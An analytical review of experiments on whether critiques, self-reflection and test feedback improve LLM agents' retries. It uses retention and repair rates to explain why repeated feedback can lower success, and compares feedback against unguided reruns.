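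| | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at first (percent) | 44.6 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| Change with general advice on the task | −3.4 | +2.5 | +0.7 | +4.5 |
| Change with the trajectory to reflect on | −6.0 | +12.3 | +3.7 | +6.7 |
| Change with a critique by Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | +10.7 | +4.5 | +8.6 |
| Change with the trajectory and test results | +0.4 | +15.2 | +15.4 | +14.6 |

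The third row is the closest to Self-Refine, since the agent reads its own earlier attempt and works out what to do differently. The fourth is closer to Zhang and colleagues' setup, since a separate model reads the whole trajectory and comments on the actions. That critique lowered none of the four scores. The general advice came from a model that had not seen the attempt, yet MiniMax also scored lower after receiving it. A drop after feedback therefore doesn't by itself show that the critic misread the trajectory.

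MiniMax solved 119 of its 267 first attempts. After reflection, it failed 36 of those and solved 20 that it had failed before. If each of these 56 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur slightly less than one time in twenty. That overstates the strength of the evidence, because the three attempts at each task are related.

MiniMax lost a similar number of successes, 37, when it also received the test results. In those cases it had a record of a working attempt and confirmation that the attempt had passed, but it still failed to reproduce the solution in a clean environment. A wrong diagnosis is unlikely to explain these losses. Liu and colleagues' own method, which condenses the trajectory into useful steps and unfinished requirements, lost only nine successes and repaired 30 failures. Agents may therefore need help repeating successful steps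 as much as they need criticism of their mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also ran three rounds of feedback on the hard tasks. They reported only cumulative success, so the results do not show whether the third round was worse than the first. Luan and colleagues used a newer DeepSeek model and reran only failed tasks, so earlier successes could not be lost in their results either.

Three rounds can produce steady improvement when the feedback comes from checking the work. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), teams of coding agents built software over three rounds. After each round, an evaluator listed the requirements that the program still failed, and the agents continued from the existing code. In 94.7 percent of 300 runs, the score was higher after the third round than after the first. The extra working time probably explains some of the improvement,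 since many of one model's first rounds reached the 90-minute limit with parts of the program unfinished. The agents also kept their earlier work, so they did not have to redo what already worked.

The benefit of feedback from an outside judge can still depend on the model. *DecompGym* (2026) tested agents that design algorithms for difficult planning problems and compared feedback-based retries with fresh attempts. Within three attempts, feedback raised the number of problems Claude Sonnet 5 solved from 61 to 78 out of 81, while GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with feedback and 76 without it. Feedback helped most when it could identify a specific defect, such as an unproven claim that a solution was the best possible, but most of Luna's failures were solutions that fell short of the required quality.

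## How can repeated feedback lower the success rate?

Repeated feedback lowers an agent's success rate when the agent newly fails more tasks than it newly solves. An agent that attempts every task again may fail some it solved before, and the more it has solved, the more it can lose. It can therefore correct a good share of its mistakes and still end up worse. Such losses presumably explain why MaAS did worse on GAIA after critiques from CRITIC.

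### The effect of one round

Let a be the current success rate, r the retention rate and p the repair rate. After the next round, the agent's successes consist of the old ones it kept, which make up a × r of all tasks, and the failures it repaired, which make up (1 − a) × p:

next success rate = a × r + (1 − a) × p

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived this equation for models that revise their own answers. It adds the share of answers that stay correct to the share that become correct, so it holds for any single round, whatever caused the changes. ChatGPT's rates with CRITIC on GSM8k give 0.725 × 0.957 + 0.275 × 0.322 = 0.782, which matches the reported score.

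The success rate rises only if the agent repairs more tasks than it loses:

(1 − a) × p > a × (1 − r)

This condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves. With a repair rate of 30 percent, an agent that solves 40 percent of its tasks must keep 55 percent of its successes to break even. An agent that solves 80 percent must keep 92.5 percent, and one that solves 95 percent must keep 98.4 percent. A critic that helps a weak agent could therefore harm a strong one, even if it finds the same share of mistakes in both.

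Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo the multiple-choice questions in CommonsenseQA, then asked each one again. The model corrected 52.9 percent of its wrong answers but kept only 81.7 percent of its right ones, so its score fell from 85.0 percent to 77.4 percent. It would have needed to keep about 91 percent of its right answers to avoid a lower score.

### The effect of many rounds

If r and p stay the same from round to round, the success rate moves towards a fixed level, at which repairs and losses cancel out. Setting the next success rate equal to the current one gives that level:

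L = p / (1 − r + p)

The success rate after t rounds is then

aₜ = L + (r − p)ᵗ × (a₀ − L)

where a₀ is the success rate of the first attempt. The starting point has no effect on the final level, only on whether the agent climbs or falls to reach it. An agent that starts above L gets worse with each round. The gap shrinks by the factor r − p every time, so most of the damage or benefit comes early.

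*MarkovScale* (2026) also describes repeated revision as a Markov chain with two states, right and wrong. In such a chain, the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. That is a strong assumption for an agent that carries notes from several earlier attempts.

### Tests on question answering

Asking a model to be more critical tends to raise the repair rate and lower the retention rate. Yang and colleagues tested three prompts with Llama3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model's initial accuracy was 62.3 percent. One prompt repeated the question, another told the model that its answer was probably right, and the third began "Are you sure?" The last two columns of the table below show the results of applying the equations to the measured rates.

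| Prompt | Retention (percent) | Repair (percent) | Score after one revision | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | 86.0 | 29.8 | 64.8 | 68 |
| "Probably right" | 96.1 | 8.9 | 63.2 | 70 |
| "Are you sure?" | 54.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 58 |

The doubtful prompt doubled the repair rate but also made the model change almost half of its right answers to wrong ones. Judged by repair rate alone, it would look like the best of the three prompts.

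Training can produce a more extreme version of the same problem. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama2-7B, only on examples in which it had to correct a wrong answer. On BoolQ, it then corrected 98.9 percent of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3 percent of its right ones, and its score fell from 58.8 to 41.5 percent. It had apparently learned to reverse whatever answer it saw. Training on a mixture of right answers to keep and wrong answers to correct worked much better. The model kept 83.7 percent of its right answers, compared with 75.8 percent after ordinary training, and corrected 57.8 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 42.8 percent.

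The long-run formula comes from *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict the score over five rounds. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones in tests on eight models and eight sets of questions and programming tasks, though not every model was tested on every set.

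They also gave Llama3-8B sets of artificial first answers that were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent correct. Its score moved towards the same level from every starting point, including 100 percent. In another test, on GSM8k, the "Are you sure?" prompt lowered the score over successive rounds, as the formula predicts when the long-run level is below the starting point.

### Where constant rates fail

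These experiments made constant rates likely because the model saw only its latest answer each time, so the third revision was much the same task as the first. Yang and colleagues checked that the rates stayed nearly constant for one model, Llama3-8B, and left multi-step tasks and outside feedback to future work. An agent that keeps its earlier critiques gets a different prompt in every round, and a bad critique can do more harm as later ones build on it.

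The success rate can also fall because the remaining tasks are harder. Suppose an agent has failed 100 tasks. It has a 60 percent chance of repairing each of 50 tasks in any round and no chance with the other 50. If it retries only the failures, its repair rate is 30 percent in the first round (30 of 100), 17 percent in the second (12 of 70) and about 8 percent in the third (roughly 5 of 58). The rate falls because the easier repairs come first, even though the agent and the critic haven't changed. A forecast based on a constant 30 percent rate would be 66 repairs after three rounds instead of 47, and eventually all 100, although only 50 of the tasks can be repaired.

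The effect of repeated feedback also depends on the answer format. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that models writing free text often improved their answers in the first one or two rounds, but the meaning tended to drift in later rounds. On multiple-choice questions, models reliably kept right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. If drift makes some right answers wrong, a model's score could rise and then fall. The constant-rate formula cannot produce this rise and fall as long as retention is higher than repair.

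The long-run level is therefore best used to compare feedback methods under the same assumption. It is much less reliable as a forecast for a real agent.

### Why retrying only the failures changes the result

If a system retries only the tasks it knows it has failed, its earlier successes are safe. Retention is then 1, and the equation becomes

next success rate = a + (1 − a) × p

This can never be lower than a, even if the critique is nonsense. The worst possible result is that the agent repairs nothing.

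An agent that solves half of its tasks might, after a critic's feedback, repair 20 percent of its failures and retain 70 percent of its successes. If it retries every task, its success rate drops from 50 to 45 percent. If it retries only its failures, the rate rises to 60 percent. The same critic giving the same critiques would therefore appear harmful in one experiment and helpful in the other.

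An outcome signal protects earlier successes even if neither the agent nor the critic sees it, because researchers can use it to choose which tasks to repeat. Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect signal by no longer revising an answer once it was right. Scores rose well above those from ordinary self-correction, and above the level at which it would have settled. In practice, only a user with a reliable test could protect earlier successes this way. When researchers rerun only the failures, as Luan and colleagues did, the repair rate doesn't show how many successes the same feedback would have turned into failures.

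### An experiment that counts the losses

The Terminal-Bench study by Liu and colleagues is useful here because its agents retried tasks they had solved as well as tasks they had failed. Its protocol, REFIT, starts with one recorded attempt at each task. Every feedback method is applied to that recording. All but the one that includes test results work without access to the hidden tests or the score. The agent then makes a new attempt with each kind of feedback, each time in an empty conversation so that only the feedback carries over.

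REFIT measures the value of a feedback method g as the average change in success:

U(g) = average of (y₁ − y₀)

Here y₀ is 1 if the first attempt passed and 0 otherwise, and y₁ is defined the same way for the attempt with feedback. A lost success adds −1 to the score and a repair adds +1.

The researchers designed REFIT to evaluate their own method, DENSE, which uses four stages to turn a trajectory into an organised record of what worked and what remains to be done.

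1. A language model reads the actions and their results in order and groups consecutive ones that serve the same purpose into a subtask. It then groups subtasks into larger ones until a single tree covers the attempt.
2. Within each subtask, it condenses repeated tries into what the paper calls a shortcut. This lists the dead ends, the method that worked and the observation that supports it.
3. It works up the tree and checks whether later steps solved earlier problems. It can mark a problem as solved only if the trajectory contains concrete evidence.
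4. It writes the feedback, with short summaries of finished subtasks and more detail on unfinished ones.

In the paper's constructed example, an agent has to save the total of a sales file and draw a bar chart. Its first attempts at the total fail because of a missing library and a wrong delimiter, but it then saves the total and reads it back correctly. It can't draw the chart because all three plotting tools it tries are unavailable. An ordinary critique might focus on the missing chart. DENSE also keeps the working method for the total, which the agent will need because its next attempt starts without the saved file.

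The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the change from the first attempt in brackets. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the general advice, both kinds of critique and the DENSE feedback.

| Feedback | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 44.6 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| General advice on the task | 41.2 (−3.4) | 53.9 (+2.5) | 69.3 (+0.7) | 43.8 (+4.5) |
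| Trajectory for self-reflection | 38.6 (−6.0) | 63.8 (+12.3) | 72.3 (+3.7) | 46.1 (+6.7) |
| Critique written with the whole trajectory in view | 44.6 (0.0) | 62.1 (+10.7) | 73.0 (+4.5) | 47.9 (+8.6) |
| Critique of each action without hindsight | 42.7 (−1.9) | 65.4 (+14.0) | 73.0 (+4.5) | 46.8 (+7.5) |
| DENSE | 52.4 (+7.9) | 73.3 (+21.8) | 75.7 (+7.1) | 50.9 (+11.6) |
| Trajectory and test results | 44.9 (+0.4) | 66.7 (+15.2) | 83.9 (+15.4) | 53.9 (+14.6) |

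The effect of the same self-reflection procedure ranged from a loss of 5.99 points to a gain of 12.35, depending on the model. Among the methods that didn't use test results, DENSE performed best for all four models. For MiniMax and DeepSeek, it also beat feedback that included test results.

DENSE also shortened the second attempts, in which agents used 19.0 to 43.6 percent fewer tokens (the units of text used to price models) than in their first. With GPT-5.5, the feedback and second attempt together cost an estimated $1.15, compared with $1.81 for the first attempt, so a user would pay about $2.96 in all.

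It is less clear which part of DENSE improves the results. GPT-5.5 scored 72.3 percent without the shortcuts and the check for solved problems, and 72.7 percent with a plain summary instead of a tree. Both scores are about three points below full DENSE, a difference of only eight or nine attempts out of 267.

The gains are also hard to explain in a password-recovery task. Kimi's first attempt found both halves of the password but never joined them or saved the result. The DENSE feedback contained the complete password and a reminder to write it to the file, and the agent finished in three tool calls. With the four other kinds of feedback that excluded test results, it used 25 to 47 calls and never wrote the file. The critic had solved part of the task itself, so the success doesn't show that a tree is a better way to present the same information.

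### Why MiniMax lost its successes

MiniMax succeeded on 119 first attempts and failed on 148. Liu and colleagues report how many of those successes were lost and how many of the failures were repaired under three kinds of feedback, so we can calculate the loss and repair rates. The long-run success rates are illustrative and assume that these two rates stay constant.

| Feedback | Successes lost | Failures repaired | Retention (percent) | Repair (percent) | Long-run level (percent) |
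|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 36 | 20 | 69.7 | 13.5 | 31 |
| Trajectory and test results | 37 | 38 | 68.9 | 25.7 | 45 |
| DENSE | 9 | 30 | 92.4 | 20.3 | 73 |

MiniMax fixed more failures with the test results than with DENSE, but its final success rate was 7.5 points lower because four times as many of its earlier successes became failures. A comparison that retried only failures would have ranked the test results above DENSE.

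The long-run levels are sensitive to small counts. If MiniMax had lost 18 successes with DENSE instead of nine, its long-run level would drop from 73 to 57 percent. The three methods would stay in the same order, but 73 percent is far too precise as a forecast of the success rate after many rounds.

Many of these successes seem to have disappeared because MiniMax didn't redo the work. It made no tool calls in 27 of the 36 losses after self-reflection and in 32 of the 37 losses after feedback with test results. It may have treated the record of finished work as a sign that nothing was left to do, even though the prompt warned that the environment was new and that it had to recreate every required file. With DENSE, it used tools in every attempt.

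Excluding the attempts that made no tool calls, self-reflection would account for nine losses, the same number as DENSE. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, so this isn't a fair estimate of what a clearer prompt would achieve. Still, the main problem seems to have been that agents failed to start work, rather than that they got bad advice.

Feedback on an unmet requirement can also lead the agent to fail requirements it had already met. In one task, MiniMax had to make a physics simulation run in at most 60 percent of its original time. Its first model was accurate but too slow, and passed three of four checks. After it saw the test results, it used 22 tool calls to explore settings and never saved a model, so it passed only one check. With DENSE, it found suitable settings, saved the model and passed all four. Across three repetitions, it succeeded three times with DENSE and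 once with test results.

### How cumulative scores hide the losses

Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to three rounds on the tasks labeled hard in Terminal-Bench, using 30 tasks for most models and 26 for DeepSeek. Each agent could read feedback from up to three earlier attempts. Their score was cumulative, so it could not fall from one round to the next.

By this measure, DENSE beat self-reflection by 3.3 points with GPT-5.5, 6.7 with Kimi, 7.8 with MiniMax and 10.3 with DeepSeek. Counting all three repetitions of each task, these leads amount to three to eight more solved cases. They suggest that DENSE helps agents find a solution at some point in four attempts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agents that tried four times without feedback, so the rise from the first attempt could partly reflect repetition.

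The cumulative score, which is the share of tasks solved at least once, can be misleading. In the constant-rate model, with MiniMax's rates after self-reflection on the full set of tasks, this score would rise to 64 percent over three rounds, while the success rate of the latest attempt would fall from 45 to 33 percent.

It therefore matters which measure a study uses. *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a training method with Reflexion. The researchers gave two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, up to three attempts, with a written reflection between attempts. Besides ALFWorld, they used ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments in text, and SearchQA, which requires the agent to search for answers.

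| Task set and model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 8B | 66.1 | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| ALFWorld, 14B | 69.5 | 76.7 | 79.6 |
| ScienceWorld, 8B | 12.9 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| ScienceWorld, 14B | 13.6 | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| SearchQA, 8B | 34.8 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| SearchQA, 14B | 36.9 | 38.1 | 43.6 |

Every score rises with every attempt. The description of the test is unclear about whether the later columns count only the last attempt or any successful one, and whether the agent repeated tasks it had already solved. If the scores are cumulative, the rise is weak evidence that the reflections helped. If they count only the last attempt at every task, the agent newly solved more tasks than it newly failed after each round of reflection, which would be a much stronger result.

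If the figures are cumulative, the 8B model repaired 29 percent of its remaining ALFWorld failures on the second attempt and 20 percent on the third. This would fit the idea that easier repairs come first. On SearchQA, however, the implied repair rate goes up.

In a separate test without Reflexion, the same 8B model scored 62.9 percent on ALFWorld in a single attempt. That is 3.2 points below the first-attempt score in the first column, although no reflection is available on a first attempt. This difference gives some idea of the uncertainty, and the third attempt's gain of 4.7 points is not much larger.

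### How many losses are due to chance

Some of these losses would have happened without any feedback. If an agent solves a task with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds and then fails is q × (1 − q), the same as the chance that it fails and then succeeds. Both are highest for tasks it solves about half the time.

*ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents that operate computer interfaces. GPT-5 mini solved 52.5 percent of 278 tasks in each of two runs under identical conditions, but 17.3 percent of the tasks changed result between runs, with 24 losses and 24 repairs. Without any feedback, the retention rate was therefore about 84 percent and the repair rate about 18 percent.

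Other studies also find that results can vary between runs while the average stays steady. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 test cases five times each and had both passes and failures on 16 of them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between the share of tasks an agent solved at least once and the share it solved every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) accepted only 42.2 percent of 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench as trustworthy, and rejected the rest mainly because the results were unstable over repeated runs.

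If MiniMax lost successes at the same rate as GPT-5 mini did on ComponentBench, it would lose about 20 of its 119 by chance. It lost 36 after self-reflection, about 16 more than that, but only nine after DENSE, as if the feedback had prevented some losses. The two benchmarks are very different, so this is only a rough guide.

The test results probably helped MiniMax repair failures, while the record of a finished attempt probably led it to skip work it still had to do. Chance alone could produce an exchange as even as the 37 losses and 38 repairs with test feedback, but the 32 losses without a tool call make that explanation unlikely. Liu and colleagues may already have the data for a better baseline. They recorded three first attempts at every task, all without feedback, and counting the tasks whose result changed between those attempts would show how many successes MiniMax loses by chance.

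## Does a critique help more than simply trying again?

When an agent succeeds after a critique, the critique may have helped, or the agent may just have needed a second chance. To tell which, researchers need to compare the result with a new attempt at the same task without the critique. Several studies from 2026 make this comparison. In some of them, critiques did no better than plain reruns, especially when the critic had little information. Critiques that named a specific defect often did better. Some of the apparent benefit of diagnosis came from general advice that would have been just as useful before the agent failed.

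### What a fair comparison needs

The basic control is to rerun the agent without feedback, giving it the same number of attempts as it gets with feedback. The feedback condition may still use more compute, because the critic also reads and writes text. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 20 percent, two attempts have a 36 percent chance of at least one success. A critique that uses as much compute as an attempt must therefore raise the next attempt's chance of success from 20 percent to more than 36 percent to do better than two unguided attempts.

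Olausson, Inala and colleagues made an early version of this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2024). According to Aphale and Singh's *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), the 2024 paper found that self-repair often did no better than generating new programs independently with the same amount of computation.

A rerun shows whether feedback is better than another attempt, but not which part of the feedback helped. Other controls address that question.

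| Control | What the agent receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided rerun | No feedback | Whether feedback is better than another attempt |
| Feedback from another failure | A diagnosis of a different attempt | Whether the diagnosis has to fit the failure |
| Fixed advice | The same guidance after every failure | Whether the failure needs a diagnosis at all |
| Placebo | Similar-looking text without useful content | Whether extra text alone changes the result |

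### Critiques of a failed answer

Luan and colleagues compared feedback with reruns for three agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One). Each system attempted 200 web tasks once, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the tasks came from WebArena-Verified Hard, and 33 came from AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web questions. The systems failed in 536 of the 600 runs, and the researchers then tried six ways of repairing each failure. The table shows the percentage of failures each method repaired.

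| Method | Attempts allowed | AG2 | CrewAI | Magentic-One | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided rerun | 3 | 8.19 | 3.80 | 8.84 | 6.90 |
| Self-reflection | 3 | 4.68 | 2.17 | 6.08 | 4.29 |
| Critic agent | 3 | 4.09 | 2.72 | 4.42 | 3.73 |
| Change at the last step | 1 | 0.58 | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.31 |
| Change at a random step | 1 | 2.34 | 4.89 | 3.87 | 3.73 |
| Change at a suspicious step | 1 | 16.37 | 25.00 | 18.78 | 20.15 |

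Reruns repaired 37 failures, self-reflection 23 and the critic agent 20. No difference between feedback and reruns was statistically significant within a single system. Across all three systems, reruns repaired 30 failures that the critic agent did not, and the critic agent repaired 13 that reruns did not. If each of those 43 cases were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2 percent of the time. That calculation overstates the evidence somewhat, because all three systems attempted the same tasks.

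The two feedback methods used only the failed final answer, not the trajectory. They reused that answer on all three attempts, so the agents never received feedback on their later failures. The "critic agent" was a fixed instruction to "verify assumptions, check whether the cited evidence is sufficient" and correct unsupported claims, not a separate call to a model. The experiment is therefore good evidence against giving agents fixed advice and an old wrong answer, but it doesn't show how a critic would do after reading the whole attempt.

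The experiment controls fairly well for knowledge of the failure. The rerun prompt also mentioned an earlier "failed or uncertain" attempt, so agents in all three groups had reason to think something had gone wrong.

The reruns may have been weak. They should have included at least 1,534 attempts, counting three for every failure that stayed unrepaired and at least one for every repaired failure, but Luan and colleagues recorded only 1,021 model calls for them. Either the log is incomplete or many attempts ended before calling a model. For the reruns and both feedback methods, the researchers also prompted agents for only a final answer and a short note on the evidence needed, which may have encouraged agents to answer without using the web.

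Another test shows how much luck affects these tasks. The researchers took 54 successful runs and repeated each three times with the same settings. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks had at least one failure. An agent that solves a task on its second attempt may therefore be no better at it than before.

### A change at one step

The method that repaired 20.15 percent of failures made one change at a suspicious step and used selective replay to keep the history before it.

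1. Fixed rules check each completed step for four symptoms: a violated task requirement, repetition without progress, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between a plan and what the agent did.
2. A language model confirms or rejects the symptoms that the rules found. It doesn't see the correct answer and can't add symptoms of its own.
3. A formula combines the model's confidence with other information, such as the type of step and its position in the run. The first step that scores at least 0.5, and that the system can replay, becomes the target.
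4. The run resumes at that step, with the symptoms and the evidence for them added to the agent's instructions.

With one attempt per failure, this method repaired 108 failures, almost three times as many as rerunning up to three times did. It beat each of the other five methods by a statistically significant margin in all three agent systems. The random-step control also rules out selective replay alone as the cause of the gain.

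It is less clear whether the choice of step or the guidance made the difference. At random and last steps, the agent received only a general instruction to check the requirements and correct any issue. A fuller test would also give that instruction at the suspicious step.

The researchers also applied the method only to runs they knew had failed, and it found a suspicious step in every one. If it flagged successful runs nearly as often, it could interrupt agents that were about to succeed. A user who can't check whether a run succeeded would need to know how often that happens.

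In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026), targeted changes did worse than starting again. The experiment used short programs and located suspicious lines by comparing the tests that ran them. Each line received the score

s = n_f / √(N_f × (n_f + n_p))

where N_f is the number of failing tests, n_f is how many of them ran the line, and n_p is the number of passing tests that ran it. If two tests fail and both ran a line that no passing test ran, the line scores 1. If six passing tests ran it too, it scores 0.5.

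For each failed program, a model made 16 attempts at each of three methods: rewriting the highest-scoring lines, rewriting the same number of lines elsewhere, and writing a whole new program without seeing the old one. Across 177 failed programs from three models, 10.1 percent of the new programs passed, compared with 4.4 percent of the rewrites that targeted the highest-scoring lines. New programs solved 40 tasks that targeted rewrites never solved, while targeted rewrites solved only three that new programs never solved. A fourth model produced the same pattern.

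Rewriting lines elsewhere succeeded only about 1 percent of the time, so the location probably mattered. But the difference was not statistically significant for any single model.

Targeted rewrites used about 22 tokens each, compared with 371 for a new program, but 16 of them solved only 6.8 percent of the tasks, fewer than a single new program did. In almost half of the targeted rewrites, the model reproduced exactly the lines the researchers had removed.

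Jha points out that the web experiment left far more room for change, because its agents redid everything after the chosen step, while these rewrites had to fit between unchanged lines on both sides. Selective replay can therefore make repairs that need changes in several places, which a rewrite of one short passage cannot.

The tests that a user could see were rarely enough to locate the fault. Of 488 failed programs, 212 failed only hidden tests. The visible tests allowed a targeted rewrite in 44 cases, and the researcher raised that number to 177 by also using hidden tests.

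### Advice that doesn't match the failure

Aphale and Singh tested whether a diagnosis has to fit the failure it follows. They had a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write programs to make a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes. They collected 252 failed programs and allowed up to five retries for each. They reset the scene before every retry, and in the main comparison the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

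Ordinary code produced the feedback by assigning each failure one of 14 labels and looking up a short template for that label. If the robot had lifted a cube and then dropped it, for example, the model received an instruction not to open the gripper after lifting.

| Feedback before each retry | Failures recovered within five retries (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3 |
| Template that matched the failure | 85.3 |
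| Template from a failure with a different label | 86.1 |
| One fixed template per task | 86.1 |
| Rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1 |

Matching templates recovered 17.1 percentage points more failures than plain retries. The lead was 15.9 points when both methods had 2,000 tokens and 14.7 points when both had 5,000, so using more tokens doesn't explain it. If plain retries were the only control, we would naturally conclude that diagnosis works.

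The other controls contradict that conclusion, because templates for the wrong failure worked just as well. These mismatched templates still came from the same task, so a model that had failed to grasp a cube might read an also relevant warning about dropping one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of matching ranges from 6.3 points worse to 4.8 points better than mismatched templates. The labels were also broad, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a more detailed diagnosis.

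If the advice doesn't depend on the failure, an agent could receive it at the start. The researchers tested this in 700 new scenes by using the full retry prompt, including its fixed template, on the first attempt. First-attempt success rose from 19.3 to 36.9 percent. After six attempts, the success rate was 92.4 percent, compared with 89.6 percent for matching templates and 73.1 percent for plain retries. Giving the advice early also used the fewest tokens per solved task. But the retry prompt had longer general instructions than the ordinary first prompt, so the template may not account for all of the gain.

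Critiques written by the model did worse than no feedback. In an earlier evaluation, the model read its failed program and part of the execution log, then wrote up to six sentences on what to change. Retries with these critiques recovered 56.0 percent of failures, while plain retries in the same evaluation recovered 70.6 percent. The wording of the prompts later changed, so 70.6 percent is the right baseline for the 56.0 percent. In the earliest comparisons, a flaw also let object positions vary between retries, which makes those results somewhat less precise.

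Extra text could lower recovery. In a later evaluation that kept the original wording, content-free instructions lowered recovery by 29.8 points compared with plain retries, and giving the model every template compatible with the task's goal lowered it by 36.1 points. A brief template may therefore have helped partly because it contained a few useful instructions and little else.

Even brief advice can be wrong for a task. In a nut-insertion task, the robot had to grip a nut by its rim, but the advice in the template for a failed grasp was to grip the object's center. Plain retries recovered 39 of 40 failures, and retries with the matching templates recovered 33. The advice made success less likely here, even if the labels correctly described what had gone wrong.

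The advantage also disappeared with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In the stacking task, plain retries and template-based retries recovered the same 52 of 55 failures. Plain retries left only three failures, so there was almost no room to detect a benefit from the templates.

### How a failed attempt can get in the way

A critique often comes with the work it criticises. Seeing that work can give the agent useful detail but can also keep it close to a bad solution. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested the failed code and the facts about its failure separately on three very small code models.

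The study covered 290 cases in which a model had written eight programs, none of which passed the visible tests. The model then had four more attempts under each of several conditions. A case counted as solved if at least one new program passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

| What the model received | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| No feedback or failed code | 26 |
| Failed code | 8 |
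| Failed code and placebo bullet points | 11 |
| Failed code and facts from running it | 26 |

The last two conditions used the same code, general instructions and number of bullet points. Replacing generic remarks with facts about what happened when the program ran raised the number solved from 11 to 26, which is evidence that the facts were useful. But a model that started again without any of this material did just as well, so the facts only made up for the harm that came with showing the failed code.

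İşcan cautions that an equal total doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, and that the advantage of real facts over the placebo reversed in a small separate sample. Failed code also makes a prompt longer, so the experiment can't establish that the code itself caused the harm. The models had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might use the same facts much better.

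A similar problem appeared in the robot experiment when the model had to edit its failed program. With matching templates, editing recovered 21.4 percent of failures, while writing a new program recovered 85.3 percent. The model made smaller changes when it edited. The two prompts also gave different instructions, so some of the difference may come from the instruction to edit rather than from seeing the old code.

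### Where critiques did better than new attempts

The strongest results for critiques come from experiments in which an outside check gave the critic information the agent lacked. In *DecompGym*, coding agents had to solve planning problems with a prescribed mathematical method. An attempt succeeded if the program ran, its solution was valid and within 1 percent of the best possible value, and a language model judged that the code followed the method.

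Twelve models failed a combined 119 first attempts. One retry after reflection solved 94 of these, while a new attempt without feedback solved 67. Before the reflection retry, the model read its failed code, the program's output and the judge's explanation, then wrote advice for itself. The retry received that advice along with the old code. The researchers did not test these parts separately, so the judge's explanation may account for most of the improvement.

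One task shows how such an explanation can help. Claude Sonnet 5 had to cut ordered lengths from as few pieces of stock as possible. Its program found a plan that used 87 pieces and labeled it optimal. The plan was optimal, but the program had not proved it, because it had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated. The judge rejected the attempt and identified the line that made the claim. The next program also found a plan that used 87 pieces, but it called the plan optimal only if the total matched a calculated lower bound.

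Without feedback, Claude Sonnet 5 made the same unproven claim in all ten attempts, even though the task instructions warned against it, so retrying alone did not help. Across all models, after the judge rejected an attempt, the next one succeeded in 41 of 44 cases with reflection and in 38 of 101 without it.

The benefit was much smaller when the feedback identified no defect. If a solution was valid but not good enough, the feedback indicated only that it had missed the target, not by how much or why. In these cases, reflection fixed 25 of 64 failures.

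Reflection's overall lead over new attempts, 27 tasks after one retry, depends heavily on one model and one scoring rule. Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for 17 of the 27. The lead would fall to eight if unproven claims of optimality counted as successes whenever the solution itself was good enough. It also shrinks to seven after ten attempts, by which point reflection had recovered 117 of the original 119 failures and new attempts had recovered 110.

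Token use again differed even though agents were allowed the same number of attempts with and without reflection. Reflection used more tokens per task for nine of the eleven models with comparable records. Claude Sonnet 5 used about 133,000 tokens per task with reflection and 105,000 without, but spent less time on each task with reflection because it needed fewer attempts.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of positive result. Its method, ECHO, trains a critic and an agent together. The critic reads the full trajectory and its official score, then writes one or two suggestions. The critic's training reward depends on how much the agent's score improves after the agent reads them.

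To separate the effect of the critique from that of the extra attempt, the researchers gave the agent eight new attempts with critiques and eight without, at three stages of training. The table shows the average improvement over the agent's first attempt. The tasks award partial credit, and the scores were apparently converted to a 100-point scale.

| Task set and stage of training | Without a critique | With a critique |
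|---|---|---|
| WebShop, early | 0.81 | 6.54 |
| WebShop, middle | 0.59 | 5.42 |
| WebShop, late | 0.23 | 7.54 |
| ScienceWorld, early | 0.32 | 2.82 |
| ScienceWorld, middle | 0.43 | 3.65 |
| ScienceWorld, late | 0.34 | 3.78 |

Trying again without a critique barely changed the average score, so chance doesn't explain the gains. However, the agent trained only on attempts it made after reading a critique. It had practised following this critic's advice, so the critiques may look more useful than they would be to another agent.

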